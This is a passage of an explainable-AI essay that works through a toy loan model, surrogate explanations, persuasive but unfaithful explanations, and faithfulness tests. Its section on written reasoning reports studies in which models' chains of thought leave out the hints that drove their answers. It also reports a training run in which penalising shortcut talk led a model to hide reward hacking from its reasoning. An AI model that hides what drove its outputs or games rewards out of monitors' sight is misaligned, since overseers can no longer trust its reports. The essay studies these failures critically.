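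But the lender does not have to infer this from data. Its computer reads the weights from a file whenever someone applies, and an engineer can open that file and see where the 2 is. The engineer can also add 1 to h while the program runs, which lowers Ana's score by 1 in Version A and by 2 in Version B. So non-identifiability limits what people can infer about parameters from data, but anyone who has the file can read a deployed model's parameters directly. Researchers who study larger networks depend on this access. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes them breaking trained networks into functional parts and manipulating those parts experimentally.

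Ana doesn't have the file, and neither do most people outside a company that keeps its weights secret. They lack access because of the company's decision, not because of anything about neural networks. Páez also complains that individual weights are hard to interpret, which is a problem for the engineers too. That is a good reason to think that a list of weights will help almost nobody, but not that the list is false.

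Erasmus and colleagues are right, then, that anyone who holds the weights can give a true explanation. This is of limited use, because the explanation may run to millions of numbers. They propose to shorten it by approximation, but an approximation only partly meets their own standard that an explanation must map accurately onto the world.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin thinks this problem has no solution, because explanations by surrogate model "must be wrong". A surrogate that was completely faithful to the original would equal it, and the developers could use the surrogate instead. So whenever there is still a reason to keep the black box, the explanation must fail somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong has no reason to trust it in any particular case.

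This argument applies to a simple model that claims to stand in for the whole of a complex one, but not to every simplified statement, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. "With a debt of 15, the model refuses everyone whose income is below 50" is true, though it could never replace the loan model because it covers only one level of debt. The 10% also matters less if the user knows where the errors are. A surrogate that failed only for applicants with incomes above 50 would be safe for Ben.

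Rudin's stronger point is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs well and still rely on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts in the United States use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple weighted model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and that COMPAS does not seem to be a simple weighted sum. A surrogate could therefore use race to imitate predictions that COMPAS makes from age and criminal history alone. She concludes that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, and that ProPublica's model could not show whether it does.

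So even a surrogate that matches every output of the original model can misrepresent how the original reaches them. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, since they show how predictions vary with features, not what the model computes. The new name removes the false claim, but Ana still can't learn from a summary of predictions why the model refused her.

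### Models that are true enough

Scientists often use false models, and many philosophers think that scientists learn a great deal from them. The standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It assumes that the molecules do not interact, though they do. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls these models "true enough". On her account, which Páez quotes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, a model can be true enough because it is approximately true, because it departs from the truth only in irrelevant respects, or because it fails only in cases that we do not care about. Whether it is true enough depends on what someone wants to do with it. Páez treats simple surrogates along these lines, as highly simplified models of other models.

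Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses idealisation to answer what he calls the rationalisation objection. Babic and colleagues had described post-hoc explanations as "fool's gold" that leaves people with a false impression of understanding. Fleisher's strongest version of the objection is that explanation models compute a different function from the original model and sometimes give different outputs, and that a model with both defects probably doesn't provide much understanding. He accepts that explanation models have both defects but denies that this prevents understanding, because the ideal gas law has them too and still helps us understand gases.

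His other example departs much further from the facts. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not, and biologists have used a model to explain how this habit could evolve. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Neither is true of real bats, but these assumptions remove the effects of chance and sexual reproduction, which makes it easier to see that sharing benefits the bats in the long run.

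Fleisher lists three signs that a distortion is an idealisation and not just a mistake. The distortion makes the model simpler, marks some features as making no difference, or suppresses some real influences so that others stand out. He finds all three in LIME, whose weighted sums are simple, can give unimportant features a weight of zero, and ignore the effects of large changes to the input.

The debt-only surrogate, "refuse if debt exceeds 10", also has all three signs. It is simpler than the scoring rule, gives income no influence, and makes the effect of debt stand out. But it is wrong about Cleo and ignores half of what the model uses. Fleisher says the signs are only defeasible evidence, and that a model also needs the usual support, such as accurate predictions. In that case, most of the reason to accept a model comes from that support. Deliberate simplification doesn't count for much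 by itself, because people can deliberately leave out something that matters.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of a nitrogen pollution model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the shortcut. The gas law is just as false, so the nitrogen model's problem can't simply be that it was false. Sullivan adopts Michael Strevens's view of idealisation, on which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law ignores interactions between molecules, which make almost no difference to the pressure when the pressure is low and the temperature is high. The 5 km limit fails Strevens's condition because how far nitrogen from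 roads travels makes a large difference to who is responsible for the pollution.

Sullivan turns this view into tests for explainable AI. One test requires the surrogate and the original to give the same output for every input. The debt rule fails this test because of Cleo. Real methods fail it too, and in a comparison that Sullivan cites, the best one only approached 85% agreement with the black box. Another test takes the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, removes them from the original model's input, and checks whether the decision stays the same.

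For the debt rule, the supposedly irrelevant feature is income. The loan model needs an income to run, but we can vary it from 35 to 60, the range among the six applicants, and see whether the decision ever changes.

| Applicant | Debt | Income needed for approval | Can income change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 50 | yes |
| Ben | 8 | 36 | yes |
| Cleo | 15 | 50 | yes |
| Dan | 22 | 64 | no |
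| Eve | 12 | 44 | yes |
| Finn | 5 | 30 | no |

The debt rule gives the right verdict for five applicants, but it can safely leave out income only for Dan and Finn. It is right for Ana, Ben and Eve because their incomes happen to fall on the side of the income threshold that agrees with the rule.

We can make this table only because we know the scoring rule. In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh agree with Fleisher that a simplified model can in principle provide some understanding, but they think networks are a harder case than gases. A physicist chooses what to leave out of a model and has a reasonable idea of how much it matters. With a network, we don't know how it transforms its input, so we can't say what the simplified model leaves out or when the omission will matter.

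Fleisher considers a similar worry and answers that science is in the same position, since we can understand climate change only through models. Explainable AI is better off in one respect, because anyone who can run a network can test it on as many invented inputs as they like and see where the surrogate goes wrong, which nobody can do with the climate. But such tests only compare the surrogate's outputs with the network's, and Rudin's COMPAS example shows that matching outputs can come from different features.

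### What Ana can conclude from the debt rule

Suppose the lender gives Ana the debt rule as its explanation. She might draw several conclusions from it, and we can check each against the scoring rule.

| Conclusion | True of the loan model? |
|---|---|
| With a debt of 10, I would have got the loan | Yes, at her income of 40 |
| With a debt of 10, Eve would have got it too | No, Eve would have scored 15 |
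| A higher income would not have helped me | No, an income of 50 would have been enough |
| The model refuses everyone with a debt above 10 | No, it approved Cleo |
| The model has a fixed limit on debt | No, the limit rises with income |

Her most useful conclusion is true, but the debt rule gives her no good reason to believe it. A debt of 10 is exactly what someone with an income of 40 needs for approval. If her income fell to 38 while she was paying down her debt, she would score 18 and the model would refuse her again. Eve's case is worse because the rule matches the verdict on her actual application but is wrong about what she should do for the next one. A lender who checked the rule only against past verdicts would count her case as a success for the rule.

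Ana can't even conclude from the rule that her debt mattered. The rule matches five verdicts out of six, but a model that didn't use debt might produce the same verdicts from something that tends to accompany debt, such as the number of credit cards a person holds. We know that debt mattered because we have seen the formula.

An honest simplification therefore has to come with some further information. Páez, drawing on Mittelstadt and colleagues, says that users need to know where a simplified model is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Sullivan adds that the audience makes a difference. The gas law works partly because the people who use it generally know enough physics to see where it idealises. Someone who has just lost a loan has no such background, and is likely to read a missing feature as one that doesn't count. The lender could write to Ana along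 these lines:

> This is a simplified rule, not the calculation we use. It matched our decisions for five of six applicants. It leaves out income, and people with higher incomes can be approved with more debt. Please do not use it to decide what to change before you apply again.

Every sentence in this letter is true. Its disclosures replace the false claim "The model refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 10" with the true claim "this rule matched five decisions out of six". This partly reconciles factivity with idealisation. A simplified model can be false in some respects, as long as what the lender asks Ana to believe on the basis of it is true. Fleisher accepts something close to this when he discusses the justification that people are owed for a decision. He says that if a lender tells an applicant that a low income was the reason, it had better be true that income drove the decision.

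The letter is also longer than the scoring rule, so this lender would do better to send Ana the formula. Simplifying makes sense when a model is too large to fit in a letter. But the lender would then find it much harder to learn what the simple rule leaves out, which it needs to know to write the letter honestly.

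## Explanations that convince without explaining

An honest letter about a simplified rule takes effort to write, and the lender could send Ana a shorter one that she would accept more easily. Suppose the lender writes that it refused her because she has been in her job for only eight months. She has been there for eight months, and many lenders prefer a longer employment history. Only the causal claim is false, since the loan model never reads employment history. Ana would have scored 10 even after twenty years in the same job.

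Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the usual terms for judging this letter, plausibility and faithfulness. They credit the distinction to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, but complain that many researchers still conflate the two. The employment letter is plausible because most people would find it convincing, but unfaithful because it does not match what the model computed. Conversely, "Your income minus twice your debt came to 10, and we require 20" is faithful, but Ana may not find it convincing because nobody has told her why debt counts double.

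One of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples is a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, explains the model's decisions. This component learns what a person would say about a similar case, and its text need not match what the model computed. If it had learned from loan officers' letters, it would probably mention employment history often. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation, since an obviously bad one would at least put the judge on guard.

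If Ana waits two more years in her job and applies again with the same income and debt, she will score 10 again. She could not have learned from the letter that waiting wouldn't help. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This is right about people who only read the explanation. But an employee who can run the loan model can check the explanation by resubmitting Ana's application with a longer employment history, which will get the same refusal. Technical tests of faithfulness work on larger models in a similar way, although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that the tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

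*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and redefines plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. People explain things to teach, to check someone else's grasp, to assign blame or to persuade. A lender that mainly wants Ana to stop writing has a reason to send the employment letter even if it knows the formula. The redefinition seems unnecessary, since Ana finds the letter convincing whatever the lender intended. But the point about incentives matters because it means that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be deliberate.

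### The feeling of understanding

Ana may finish the letter feeling that she now knows why the model rejected her application. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although it strongly affects which explanations people accept. He attributed it partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once you know an outcome, that you could have predicted it. Because Ana already knows that she didn't get the loan, almost any plausible reason will seem to have made the refusal likely.

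Psychologists have measured how unreliable the feeling of understanding is. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was much weaker for capital cities, film plots and procedures such as baking biscuits. They suggested that people rarely have to explain a device fully, and so seldom discover that they can't. The same is surely true of lending models, since nobody is going to ask Ana to explain one.

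In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how other people can exploit the feeling. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people use a sense of clarity as a signal that they have thought about something enough. Anyone who can produce that sense artificially can end an inquiry early, and Nguyen thinks conspiracy theories and simple bureaucratic measures both do this. The employment letter would probably end an inquiry more effectively than the formula, because the letter seems to settle the matter, while the formula raises the obvious question of why debt counts double.

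Correct answers to what-if questions are a better sign of understanding than the feeling of understanding. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* describes a climate scientist who tells her young son that greenhouse gases have warmed the planet. He says he understands, but he can only repeat her words. The paper proposes asking the listener what would have happened if things had been different, with enough variations to rule out lucky guesses. Someone still has to compare the answers with the facts, because a confident answer can be wrong. If the lender asked Ana what would have happened after five years in the job, she would confidently answer that she would have got the loan. The paper therefore also requires the explanation to be reasonably accurate about the model's internal workings.

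### Empty explanations

Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported the best-known experiment on empty explanations in 1978. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go ahead of them. Sometimes the experimenter gave no reason, sometimes a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and sometimes one that is true of everyone who uses a copying machine ("because I have to make copies"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

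| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour, it worked no better than giving no reason, which suggests that people listen more carefully when agreeing would inconvenience them more. The small-favour groups had only about fifteen people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% means that nine people agreed in one group and fourteen in the other. People may also have let a stranger use the copier without believing that the stranger had explained anything.

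Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software in 2019. They had 30 people use a prototype that recommended food. One group got real explanations, one got none, and one got "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but carry no information. The placebic explanations produced similar levels of trust to the real ones. But with about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

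Scoring explanations automatically instead of having people judge them does not solve the problem. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) tested standard measures of text quality based on word frequencies or on how well a language model can predict each word. Tautological text that explained nothing could match or beat real explanations on these measures, which is not very surprising, since repetition makes text more predictable.

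### False explanations that people trust

Misleading explanations, unlike empty ones, add false beliefs about the model. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed that misleading explanations of a black-box model could win the trust of people with relevant expertise. They used an older kind of explanation, built from a model's input features, whereas a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer in ordinary prose, on almost any subject.

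Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied an attacker who can change only the explanation, not the task or the displayed answer, and who has a language model justify a wrong answer as persuasively as possible. They varied the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout, and asked more than 200 participants how much they trusted what they saw. Participants reported nearly as much trust in the misleading explanations as in benign ones. The most effective misleading explanations resembled expert communication, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject. People were most vulnerable on harder tasks and in fact-heavy fields such as medicine and business, and less so in mathematics and law.

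Some reliance on the explanation is unavoidable, because a person who cannot check a medical answer has little else to go on. Most participants based their trust on the explanation rather than on the underlying facts or the AI system, so their trust was poor evidence of whether an explanation was any good.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately created a situation like this. They recruited 125 high school graduates who knew some science but not enough to solve problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong. One group saw only the answers, while the other four also saw some text about each answer. The share of wrong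 answers each group accepted can be calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The results support this less well than the researchers suggest. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2, so it seems to have carried some information. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, but each group judged only about a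 hundred wrong answers, so the difference is about five judgements. False trust, which they measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge.

The study shows that people accepted more than half of the wrong answers when they came with a one-sided argument or the model's reasoning. Acceptance fell below half only when people saw arguments both for and against an answer. Few products present both sides, and reading both for every answer would be tiring.

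### Making sense of an output

Some researchers think explainable AI should pay more attention to whether an explanation makes sense to its audience. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that recommends a change in a patient's medication. A standard method might report that kidney function contributed +0.15 and age +0.12, but a practitioner can learn little from these numbers about why the change makes clinical sense. They propose "Explanatory AI", which would use language models to explain why and, where appropriate, would put plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm. For their fieldwork, they interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care and interviewed six AI experts.

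The need is real, but explaining why a dose makes clinical sense is different from explaining why the model recommended it. The clinical explanation would read the same if the model had picked the dose because of a typing error in the patient's record. A nurse could use it to judge the dose, as long as she did not also take it as evidence that the model had considered the patient's kidneys. Meske and colleagues present their approach as a complement to existing methods and list faithfulness among the questions it raises.

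Cedro and Martens also want explanations that people can follow more easily, and recommend turning feature weights into a narrative. In their example, SHAP has given numbers to five features of a loan applicant. The narrative begins with the amount of credit requested, which "pushes the decision toward bad credit risk", then presents the applicant's age as a counterweight, and then mentions that she rents. It is more readable than the list and faithful to SHAP's numbers, but it describes the model as starting with the loan and moving on to her age. A reader could reasonably conclude that the model works through an application in stages. SHAP's numbers contain no such sequence, because the method averages over every order in which the features could come.

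### A model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a much better explanation than one that someone writes afterwards. The model produces its answer partly from the text it has already written, so the reasoning can be among the causes of the answer, though it can still leave out others.

Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a language model, and somebody left a line in the instructions saying the branch manager expects a refusal. The lender runs Ben's application without the line, and the model approves it. With the line, the model refuses it and writes two paragraphs about his debt. His debt was 8 both times, so the debt cannot explain why the decision changed.

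Miles Turpin and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. In one version, they showed the models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified it on other grounds in their written reasoning. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

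In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. They looked only at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The texts that left out the hint were on average longer than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

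These rates are low, but probably higher than those of ordinary language models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influenced them. The rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them, so no single percentage can measure how faithful written reasoning is in general. *Lie to Me* (2026) put DeepSeek R1 at 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, but it used different questions, hints and scoring. In the same study, the overall rate across models was 69.7% when a Claude model did the scoring and 82.6% when a different automatic method did.

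The study's comparison of the reasoning with the final answer is more useful for someone in Ana's position. It counted how often each contained words referring to the hint.

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

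The gap for three of these models is too large to be explained by the method, even though keyword counts are crude and a text can mention a hint without making clear that the answer depended on it. People who read only the answer would almost never learn about the hint. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, so the summary could also omit a hint.

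Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work otherwise. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

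This was a small run and not part of any production model, and even at the end the reasoning still mentioned most of the shortcuts. But the mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable Google run where the training process had no access to the written reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

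### Why acceptance cannot be the criterion

An explanation isn't genuine just because its audience accepts it. If it were, the employment letter would be as good as the formula, perhaps better, and a lender could improve its explanations by testing several letters and keeping the one that drew the fewest complaints. Google's training run accidentally did a version of this, because the penalty favored reasoning that looked acceptable.

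Testing whether an explanation helps people make better decisions is not a much better way to tell if it is genuine than asking whether they like it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its predictions. When the prediction is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the prediction is wrong, random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The system would be useful for warning users about wrong predictions, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which words mattered.

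Plausibility is not a bad sign, and an explanation that nobody believes will not help anyone. A persuasive explanation can also be true, even when its author chose it only because it was persuasive. Suppose a clerk who has never seen the formula tells every refused applicant "Your debts are too high for your income", because hardly anyone disputes it. The sentence is true for Ana, Dan and Eve, who would all have got the loan with no debt. Then someone with an income of 18 and a debt of 1 applies, scores 16, and receives the same sentence. She finds it as convincing as Ana did, so she pays off the debt and applies again, but her new score of 18 is still too low.

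## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

We can catch the clerk's mistake because we have the scoring rule. With a large network, usually nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. This ground-truth problem makes it easier to choose convenient standards. Schuster and Boge quote Freiesleben and König's complaint that developers define the properties their own method is good at and then score other methods by them, which turns benchmarks into "advertisement space".

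An expert's opinion can't establish whether an explanation matches the model, because the expert knows about the world and not about the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that produce the correct label from those that influence the model's prediction. If debt causes defaults but a model has learned to count credit cards instead, a faithful explanation has to mention the cards. Similarly, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the outline of a bird is not the correct saliency map for a bird classifier, since the classifier may also use the background. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests.

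### Deleting the features named as important

The most common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If those features were the important ones, the output should change a lot. But the loan model needs two numbers to run, so the tester has to replace Ana's income with another value instead of deleting it, and the result depends on which value the tester picks.

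| Replacement taken from | Change in Ana's score if income is replaced | Change if debt is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| Ben | 0 | +14 |
| Cleo | +15 | 0 |
| Finn | +5 | +20 |

SHAP attributed more of Ana's low score to income than to debt, while the gradient ranked debt higher. A tester who uses the average applicant or Cleo will conclude that SHAP ranked the two correctly, and one who uses Ben or Finn will conclude that the gradient did.

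In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved something similar for all models that are weighted sums. Multiplying each gradient by the input value is among the best-scoring methods if the tester replaces features with zero, while the plain gradient is among the best if the tester adds random noise instead. They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. The ranking again depended heavily on the replacement, so anyone promoting a method could pick the replacement that favors it.

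Deletion also produces strange inputs. A photograph with a grey hole is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so the output may drop because the picture is odd and not because it has lost information. Picard and colleagues tried existing replacements for the deleted pixels, but none both removed the information and kept the image reasonably normal. The reverse test, called insertion, starts from a blank or scrambled image and adds the top-ranked pixels first. It gave much steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images far outside the normal range, so the steadiness is not very reassuring.

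*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) deals with this problem in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution counts as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. For example, a tester could blank out words if the model had seen blanked-out words in training. The training requirement is sensible, but someone who receives a finished model cannot impose it.

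Even after testers settle what replaces a deleted feature, they can measure different things. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for explanations that pick out part of an input. Comprehensiveness is how much support for the output disappears when the chosen features are deleted. Sufficiency is how much disappears when only those features are kept, so a lower score is better. Suppose another lender gives applicants 6 penalty points for a missed payment and 10 for requesting a large loan while new in a job. An applicant with all three features has 16 points. One explanation names the large loan, and another names the missed payment.

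| Explanation | Points lost if we delete the feature | Points lost if we keep only the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The large loan | 10 | 16 |
| The missed payment | 6 | 10 |

The large loan scores higher on comprehensiveness, and the missed payment scores higher on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third score, infidelity, which compares the changes an attribution predicts with the changes that happen. They argue that neither of the first two scores is a faulty measurement of the other. A list of features can claim that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and "faithful" could mean either. The choice of test therefore has to depend on what people will use the explanation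 for.

Shanklin and colleagues discuss a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons to give a refused applicant. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in score among groups of features. Ana would be told only about her debt if the reference were Ben, and only about her income if it were Cleo. Both answers would be faithful to the model, so Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to openly justify choices such as which profile to use.

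Some tests are too easy to pass. One checks whether the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to add up pass this test trivially. If someone swapped Ana's two SHAP numbers by mistake, they would still add up to the same total.

### Randomising the model's weights

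An explanation of a model should change if the model changes drastically. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise the training examples because there is no pattern to learn. In each case, they compared the new saliency maps with the originals.

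Plain gradient maps changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomized, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals and produces cleaner pictures, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference input to the real one, had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers were randomized, so someone who only looked at the pictures could have missed that the map's positive and negative values were scrambled almost immediately.

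Later researchers disputed what a failure means. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A trained network and a random one may therefore both respond to it, and a good method could rightly produce similar maps for both. They built tasks where the correct maps should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting both objects for an untrained network but only the relevant one for the trained network.

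Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a method that produced random dots would score extremely well on the test, because two maps of random dots hardly resemble each other. They also argue that if the lower layers of a network discard part of an image, the output can't depend on that part whatever happens in the layers above, so a faithful map should keep it blank. This explains well why maps stay similar when only the upper layers are random, but it explains less well why guided backpropagation's maps stayed similar when every layer was. In their deletion tests, guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, the reverse of the ranking from randomisation.

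Passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. A failure is a good reason to be suspicious of the explanation, provided that the correct explanation should have changed when the weights changed.

### Comparing several methods

Practitioners often run several explainers on the same prediction and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom said they almost always used several explainers. Twenty-one of the 25 had often seen explainers disagree. One had seen a loan refusal where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explainer and weighed against it according to another.

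Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' complaints into six measures. Four compare the top features of two explanations by whether they are the same, appear in the same order, have the same sign, or match in both order and sign. The other two compare how the explanations rank a chosen set of features. The researchers then applied six explainers to models for tables, text and images.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole regions (a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies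 of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

In a separate online study, participants saw pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Bove and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP can disagree even when both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions. They warn that when explanations disagree, a lender could pick the one that makes an unfair decision look reasonable. Developers can also build a biased model that looks fair when examined with some post-hoc explainers.

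Agreement between explainers does not prove that their explanations are right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them more, with an adjustable level of agreement. That may spare users some confusion, but agreement that developers have trained for is no longer independent evidence of correctness.

### Two criteria of robustness

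Schuster and Boge propose two criteria, each with two parts, for when agreement between explanation methods should count as evidence. They take the idea from experimental science, where a result is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses all produce it. Let z be an input together with the model's output for it, and let E(z) and F(z) be explanations of that output by two different methods. Where necessary, F's explanations are converted into the same form as E's, for instance by turning SHAP values into a heatmap.

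Explanatory robustness (ER) compares methods:

ER-1: distance between E(z) and F(z) < ε

ER-2: if z and z′ differ by more than γ, then distance between E(z) and F(z′) > ε′

Explanation method robustness (EMR) compares one method's explanations of different cases:

EMR-1: if z and z′ differ by less than α, then distance between E(z) and E(z′) < δ

EMR-2: if z and z′ differ by more than α′, then distance between E(z) and E(z′) > δ′

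The Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the context. The same conditions can apply to whole models instead of single cases, in which case similar models should get similar explanations and different models should get different ones. Schuster and Boge also offer weaker versions of ER-2 and EMR-2 that allow occasional exceptions, since the same explanation is sometimes appropriate for two different cases.

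Neither criterion is enough alone. A method can be perfectly consistent but wrong every time, and comparing it with other methods might reveal this. Several methods can agree by luck or because they share a fault, so Schuster and Boge want each method to pass EMR before anyone compares it with the others. They count the unchanged maps in the randomisation experiments as failures of EMR-2 for whole models.

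Even together, the criteria can't rule out explainers agreeing on a wrong explanation. Suppose two edge detectors were offered as explainers of an image classifier. They would produce similar outlines for similar photographs and different outlines for different ones, and they would agree with each other. They would pass all four conditions for single cases without using the classifier at all, except on rare pairs of near-identical photographs that the classifier labels differently. They would reliably fail only the whole-model versions of ER-2 and EMR-2.

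Schuster and Boge describe the criteria as necessary for trust, which seems too strict. The gradient of the loan score is correct for every applicant, but it fails even the weaker version of EMR-2 because it is the same for all of them, however different they are. EMR-1 can also penalise a faithful method because, as Bove and colleagues note, a model's behaviour may change abruptly between similar cases. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that nobody yet knows how closely meeting their criteria correlates with being correct, and that finding out will require benchmarks where the correct explanation is known.

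### Models with a known answer

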